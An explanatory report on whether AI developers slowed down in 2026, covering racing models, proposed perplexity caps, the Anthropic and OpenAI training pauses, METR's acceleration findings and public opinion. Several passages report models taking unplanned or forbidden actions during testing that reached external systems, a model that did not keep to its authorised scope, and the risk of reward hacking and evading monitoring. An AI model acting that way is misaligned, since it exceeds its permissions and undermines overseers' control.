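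Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by your country 1, a world led by its rival *v*, and the shared order the average, (1 + *v*)/2. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 and rushing yields 0.5, so holding back is better if *v* is above about 0.11. If the rival rushes, standing aside yields 0.4*v* and getting there first yields 0.5, so your country rushes too. A government that places almost no value on a world led by its rival would rush in either case, even though rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

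The players also have to agree that the danger is real. As Carlsmith notes, someone who thinks it isn't will race whatever the others do, and may not want an agreement under which everyone slows. In Grace's game, too, everyone builds if the risk is low enough. Better assurance can therefore hold back only companies that already worry about the risk.

Companies may also find it hard to stop for reasons these games leave out. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who told a reporter that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them but feel unable to stop on their own. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that organisations end up speeding the arrival of powerful AI, whatever their original goal.

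### Racing to the precipice

Companies usually have to decide how much care to give up for speed, not simply whether to race or slow down. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) as a contest between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, and everyone gets a payoff of 0.

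If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's skills, the result is easy to work out. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It stays behind as long as

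*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore still win with a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.5, the risk falls to 60%. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that additional teams can increase the danger, especially when skill matters little compared with willingness to take risks. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is just behind can take the lead by cutting safety slightly, while one that doesn't know its position would have to give up safety for an uncertain gain.

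The model is very simple, with one race, one winner, a single choice of safety level for each team, and no way to make agreements. Still, it suggests that companies should be careful about what they disclose. Evidence that a rival is keeping its promise makes it easier to hold back, but evidence that the rival is only just ahead may make it harder. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's training results because they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

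### What assurance would require

Outsiders can't currently check most of what developers say about their own restraint. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date for pretraining, and nobody will see the actual one. Anthropic has also said it won't use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it, but it exempts safety work and decides for itself which projects qualify. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that even OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

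Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says neither company has fully kept it, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. He also expects companies to write risk reports that satisfy the rules without revealing much. Anthropic, for example, wrote a safety framework to comply with a California law but keeps a separate one that it treats as the real framework.

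A promise to stop large pretraining runs would be much easier to check than a promise to stop looking for better algorithms. Large runs depend on chips whose supply chain has few companies in it, which Carlsmith considers a major source of leverage. An inspector with access to a data centre and its records could probably tell whether such a run was under way. Researchers looking for better algorithms, however, can test many ideas in small experiments and remember what they learned.

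Any agreement among American companies would leave out their foreign rivals. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lead at 6 or 7 months, but says it would be 13 or 14 months if China couldn't follow the United States so closely. Following helps Chinese developers because they can train their models on the output of American ones, which is called distillation, and copy methods that others have already shown to work.

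If this is right, Chinese developers would slow down somewhat when American ones did. Suppose following American models closely saves them six months, and American companies hold back each new model for an additional six months. The Chinese developers would have nothing new to learn from during that time, so the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it.

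One reason is that progress depends on proportional growth in computing power. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a developer that permanently gives up half of its training compute falls behind by ln 2 / ln 15 of a year, or about three months. It would fall further behind if it also ran fewer experiments. Estimates of how much China gains by following American developers are also uncertain, and a long American slowdown would give Chinese developers time to find their own methods.

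Open-weight models also make it harder for developers to hold back. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run or modify it, and the developer can't recall it or supervise its use. An agreement to delay releases is therefore of little use once someone has published a comparable model. A limit on training new models would be less affected, because only a few organisations have enough chips to improve on the most advanced models, even if they start from a published one.

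American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree on such limits by themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products might well qualify. Good intentions may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its rule against competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe work.

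Each company may still slow down on its own, publish its safety standards and hope that others adopt them. The legal risk increases when companies discuss dates or make their promises depend on one another, although those steps are what would assure each company that the others will slow down too. A law that set the limits would remove most of the legal risk. Amodei wants legislation for the broader reason that he doesn't think voluntary measures will make every company comply.

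### OpenAI's proposed limits

Even companies that trusted one another would need to agree on where to stop. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

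The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text that it hasn't seen before and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the *i*-th token that actually followed, then over *N* tokens

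log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N).

Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values mean better predictions.

OpenAI has published log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a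 successor to the current method of reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

He admits that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different test data, so their figures aren't comparable, and OpenAI's figures come from its internal code. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, because part of any text is unpredictable. It also doesn't correspond to any particular task. Most seriously, it doesn't reflect improvements that developers make after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

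In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
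| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent rate, but their losses are almost identical. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the much stronger o3. Kaplan warns that developers under such a limit might rely even more on reinforcement learning. This could make things worse, because a badly designed reward can teach an agent to pursue a high score instead of what its developers wanted.

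*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) shows that companies could also cheat. A model that never uses the letter Z gives zero probability to every token that contains it, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. The researchers also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training, and such models could then help build stronger ones despite the limit.

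They nevertheless support the proposal if a reasonable third party decides whether companies are complying. It would still slow progress, and companies could tighten the rules as they discovered loopholes. Larsen and colleagues worry more about overhang, because researchers would continue to find better algorithms while the limit kept them from using those algorithms fully. Someone could steal the algorithms, or a company could use them all at once after the limit ended. They therefore also want to restrict research on pretraining algorithms, though compliance would be harder to verify.

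A limit on computing power would have a different weakness, because it would not account for gains in efficiency. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute as a basis for pacing, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity reflects those gains, at least in pretraining.

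Kaplan would combine several measures instead of relying on one threshold. They include tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI is speeding up research, and external auditors working inside the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. Combining measures seems better than using perplexity alone, but it would give developers more to argue about, since a model might be allowed under one measure and prohibited under another. OpenAI's plan also lacks an enforcer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

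### Marketing and regulatory capture

Critics suspect that developers talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Tech Trenches compares Amodei's second essay with the industry's warnings since 2019. It notes that Anthropic released new models ten days after his first essay and again ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay affected only a training run that customers couldn't see.

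Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, in its S-1 filing. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. The earlier disclosure makes the announcement look more like marketing, but it also makes the delay more credible. A company can face legal action over a false statement in such a filing, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

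Critics who accuse a leading company of regulatory capture mean that it promotes rules which mainly protect it from competitors. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this strategy in 2025. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of its main lobbyists then promised revisions, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

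The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, according to UA.News, that regulatory capture usually takes years and happens mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. This is only a partial answer, since the draft bill became public through a leak. Amodei's position in November is better evidence for the defence. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted protection from regulators and courts would normally ask for the opposite. But he took this position after the draft was criticised, so he may have been responding to public pressure. Even rules that favour large companies could reduce a real danger, so critics of Anthropic's motives still have to judge the rules themselves.

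### Who gains from caution

A reputation for caution can be valuable. Amodei says many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz accepts that this works, but thinks the practices at "the top" are still far from adequate. He also thinks that Anthropic encourages others to hurry towards superintelligence by competing so hard.

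Delay can also be expensive, particularly for a company with spending commitments as large as Anthropic's. If a rival releases a better model first, business customers can switch within weeks. OpenAI says its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". Staff and shareholders at both companies would lose money if a long slowdown reduced the value of their shares.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of 30 November, when the delay made headlines. At the valuation of its flotation, that is roughly $105 billion, while six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate comes to less than $8 billion. If the essay had caused the whole rise, the delay would have been very profitable for shareholders, which would suggest that investors reward restraint.

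However, MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track these indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. Tech Trenches, which reports both facts, says it can't tell how much of the rise was due to the essay and how much to the funds' buying. Investors who had read the S-1 also knew about the delay already. The 7% rise is therefore very weak evidence that investors reward restraint, though it suggests that a six-week delay didn't alarm them. A year's delay, with rivals still releasing new models, would test their patience much more.

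## Have developers slowed down, and did progress slow with them?

Before 2026, developers had delayed releasing finished models but had rarely, if ever, announced that they were stopping training because a model might be dangerous. OpenAI made two such announcements that year, and Anthropic delayed a generation of models by at least six weeks. The best models still kept improving, partly because most of the developer's other work continued during each interruption.

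### From GPT-2 to the letter of 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The company withheld it because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It first published a version less than a tenth of that size, then larger ones in May and August. It released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published a copy of the same size for about $50,000 of computing. The public waited nine months for the full GPT-2, but OpenAI's research continued, and in 2020 the company presented GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

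OpenAI also held back GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022, spent about six months testing and adjusting it, and released it in March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. In it, the institute asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

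No major laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was describing the company's existing plans, and he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Google said in May that it was already training Gemini. Musk signed the letter but announced xAI in July and had a chatbot by November.

Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 for about a year, so release dates alone might suggest that the laboratories had complied with the call to pause. Release dates are also weak evidence about the pauses of 2026, because a laboratory can delay a release for ordinary reasons or keep releasing models while training is halted.

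### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic would pause training more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready. The pause would depend on a model's capabilities, whereas the 2023 letter had proposed a fixed date and duration.

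Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons. But it never announced a pause under the policy, and version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

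Version 3.0 relied on safety roadmaps and published risk reports, so readers had to judge whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the first report's analysis of automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It had also neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

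Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic chose to delay its next pretraining run. No rule required the delay or sets a condition for ending it.

### The interruptions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. About two months later, businesses could buy Claude Fable 5, a model from the next generation. Anthropic had delayed release but continued to develop new models.

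The summer and autumn interruptions affected training itself. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July that models took unplanned or forbidden actions during testing, some of which reached external systems, though without significant consequences so far.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

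Anthropic had also cut back. Its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated workplace where a model practises tasks. A developer can switch off some of them and keep training in the others.

OpenAI's second pause followed another incident in September and was broader than the first. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (Press Trust of India, 2026) quotes the company as stopping all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. Pretraining consists of predicting text and requires no tools, so it may well have continued.

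OpenAI ended this pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That means the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably an error for the 20th. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents test its containment and repaired the weaknesses they found. It now trains frontier models without internet access, which could slow some kinds of training for much longer than 11 days.

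OpenAI didn't announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have believed it was still suspended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits hadn't verified this.

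At the end of September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI continued the series, and GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two highest-scoring models that Hong later tested on Epoch's office work.

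Anthropic's delay of pretraining from November to January is the longest interruption with a stated length. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The transfers could slow capabilities research for longer than the delay does, particularly if these people don't return in January.

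| Case | What stopped | For how long | What continued | Trigger | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April | General release | About two months, until Fable 5 was on sale | Development and use by selected organisations | The model's skill at finding software flaws | Anyone could see that it wasn't on sale |
| OpenAI, August | RL on models meant for deployment; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | Other work, and preparations to release GPT-6 Astra | Incidents in July and growing capabilities | No outside check announced |
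| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks | Other training | Incidents during evaluations | No outside check announced |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools | 11 days, to 1 October | Public products, probably pretraining | A new incident | METR and Redwood knew the systems but hadn't verified the fixes |
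| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Never released, as far as is known | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra | Results of internal tests | Anyone could see the missing release, but not the test results |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next generation | At least six weeks | Releases, and apparently other research | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Nobody outside the company so far |
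| Anthropic, 14-day rule | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days per model | Safety work and use of older models | The same higher standard | Anthropic decides which projects qualify |

Meta also delayed the launch of its Muse model. In September, Mark Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

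### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether progress slowed comes from Anthropic, one of the two companies that interrupted their work. METR's staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. They saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, data on algorithmic efficiency, and forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes METR's summary of this material because Anthropic redacted the detailed description. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic refused a small number of requests.

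METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress in one. Anthropic had published lower estimates of 1.5 or more when it released Opus 5.5 and 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

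The evaluators had not expected so much acceleration. Diminishing returns should make each improvement harder to find, and progress has depended heavily on growth in compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than the 1.9 figure because it can't be calculated directly from a set of scores. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

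Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. The two figures are still compatible. If AI makes a share *f* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

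1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/12).

This equals 2 when *f* is about 0.55. Making slightly more than half of the work twelve times faster would double the overall pace, and the remaining work would then take up about nine tenths of the time.

The estimate could be too high. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the index favours tasks that a program or another model can grade, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a fair baseline were 20% higher, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and found that the index had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

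The public can't evaluate most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR wrote about 100 pages, but it could disclose only that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speed-up are also commercially sensitive. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from developers for its work, though they give it free access to their models.

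Anthropic's own reporting was less informative than it could have been. Its public risk report in August stated that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version that gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

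METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have passed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

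Public data allow a rough check. The record on Epoch's index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year, 1.4 times the usual 14. Both scores are uncertain by several points, and measuring from one record-breaking model to another can give a misleading rate. Still, progress in the industry's best public models seems to have sped up less than progress inside Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's gain may come from catching up with rivals, and some may not yet show up in public models.

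METR finished its work on 29 October, before Anthropic was due to start the run it postponed, so the report describes the pace before the delay, but it does cover the period of the summer's restrictions. Anthropic completed one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. Pausing the riskier RL environments for several weeks evidently didn't stop Anthropic from finishing a model about every six weeks.

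### What rivals did meanwhile

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Meted published an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, the same week. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. On 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, at first with restricted access (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

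The companies had probably trained these models before they knew about the pauses, so the launches don't show that anyone sped up to exploit them. But no rival is known to have stopped training in response. In September, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, and Google presented its new frontier model less than three weeks later.

The companies that slowed down kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described its paused environments. It followed with another model about ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November, while the pretraining delay was in force. Customers would hardly have noticed that either company had slowed down, except for the absence of GPT-6.1 Astra.

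### Can outsiders verify the November delay?

Anthropic mentioned the delay in its S-1 filing, published on 26 October, before or just as the postponed run was due to begin. Amodei therefore can't have invented the delay at the end of November to explain a missed date. This partly answers Tech Trenches' objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date.

But the filing could be true and still leave out relevant facts. Anthropic may have known in October that its data or its new computing clusters wouldn't be ready until January. Developers often miss internal deadlines, and if the November date was never realistic, the delay would look longer than it is. The security work also has commercial value, so Anthropic might have wanted to do it anyway. It has built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, which make it harder to steal the weights or the methods behind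 them, and it reports having fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The filing also can't show what Anthropic does with the chips it had reserved for the run. Anthropic could leave them idle, though that is unlikely given their cost, or use them for smaller experiments, RL on existing models, or serving customers. These choices determine how much the delay slows progress.

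An evaluator with the access METR had could settle most of this. METR's staff learned when three unreleased models had finished training, so they could presumably also have confirmed when a run was supposed to start. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will report on its own rate of progress, but an outside assessment covering November to January would be more convincing, particularly if it included the training schedule as it stood in the summer.

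### How much time was lost

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning twice, for 25 days in total, though the first pause applied only to models meant for deployment. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so a complete 25-day halt in progress would set it back by about one point. A six-week halt would set it back by 1.6 points, or 3.2 if progress is now twice as fast. Epoch's 90% interval for a single model can span seven points, so nobody could detect losses of this size in the scores.

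Adding up different companies' pauses would overstate how much they delayed progress. The strongest developer's work defines the frontier, so a pause slows the frontier only if the company pausing was about to advance it. OpenAI paused in late September, when Anthropic was finishing the last of its three unreleased models.

Anthropic may also recover some of the six-week delay. Researchers can improve their methods while they wait, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one planned for November. At the illustrative growth rates used earlier, better algorithms alone sustain about 41% of the usual pace of progress. Six more weeks of algorithm research would therefore recover about two and a half weeks, even if Anthropic added no chips. The gain would be smaller if moving staff to safety work slowed that research.

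The 14-day rule could matter more in the long run, because it applies to every new model. If Anthropic finishes a model every six weeks, its capabilities researchers have to work without the newest one a third of the time. In the extreme case, where nobody can start on the next model without the newest one, each cycle would take eight weeks instead of six, and progress would slow to three quarters of its former pace. The actual effect is surely much smaller for now, because researchers still have the previous model and AI mostly assists people. The rule would slow Anthropic more as AI took over more of the research.

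Suppose, pessimistically, that Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and advanced at 1.9 times its pre-October 2025 pace for the rest. Its average pace for the year would still be about 1.7 times the old one (46/52 × 1.9). Progress would have to stop for almost 25 weeks to bring the average down to the old pace.

Up to October, developers lost time mainly in reinforcement learning and releases. Each delay whose length they gave lasted a few weeks at most. Pretraining delays began only in November, and the delayed run will not produce a finished model until well into 2027. The evidence so far isn't enough to tell how that model will compare with what Anthropic would otherwise have had, or whether the company will start the run in January.

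## Is public fear slowing AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted work in 2026 because of their own fears. Much of the public is worried too, but people can worry about a technology while using it, paying for it and voting on other issues. In the United States, public opposition has most visibly affected data centres, where opponents usually complain about electricity bills and water rather than losing control of AI.

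### What people say about AI

Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. It reports these results for each year since 2021, in per cent.

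| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became popular. Concern has hardly changed since, and the two-point rise in the last year could be chance. The latest survey ended before July, when developers began reporting that their models had reached outside systems during tests, so it can't show how people reacted to that news.

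The question covers every kind of concern, so someone who fears for her job and someone who fears human extinction give the same answer. Pew finds that worry about job losses is growing. In a 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web (2026) cites, only 17% of the public expected AI to be good for the country over the following two decades, compared with 56% of AI experts.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in early 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was 50% in the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea. Pew's survey didn't include China, but in a late 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman, 87% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Ipsos found a similar gap in 2024, when 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States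 saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products.

Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, and some people may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The gap is probably too large for these biases to explain fully. If so, public fear is weakest in China, the country that American developers most often cite as the reason they can't slow down.

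### Support for slowing down

In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. In a survey of 3,513 people in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

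Gallup's question is better evidence than Pew's on this point because it mentions a drawback, slower development. But it doesn't specify how much slower, and someone worried only about leaks of personal data would also choose the first answer. The result shows wide support for rules that might slow AI, which is a weaker position than wanting to stop it.

Few people seem to vote on AI. Data centres featured heavily in the November 2026 US midterm campaign, but Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that they weren't among the top issues for most voters. The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) lists the cost of living, groceries and health care as bigger issues. Loss of control over AI presumably ranked lower still, since candidates talked about it much less than about electricity prices.

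### Do worried people refuse to use AI?

Fear would directly cut developers' income if it made people stop using AI, but so far worried people have used it more. Jeffrey Gottfried, an associate director of research at Pew, said in a statement quoted by The Next Web that Americans increasingly use chatbots but remain highly sceptical of AI. Anthropic's revenue has multiplied since concern jumped in 2023.

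Most of that money comes from businesses, and a worried employee can't usually cancel her employer's subscription. Avoiding AI also takes more effort than avoiding genetically modified food did in Europe, where shoppers could easily buy conventional products instead. Sales have kept growing, though surveys and accounts can't rule out that they would have grown faster if people had been less worried.

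### Statements, resignations and elections

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

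The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute was itself campaigning for developers to wait for proof of safety, which is hard to object to when the question doesn't mention what people would give up. No frontier developer stopped work in response to the statement, and the pauses of 2026 came much later, mostly after security incidents.

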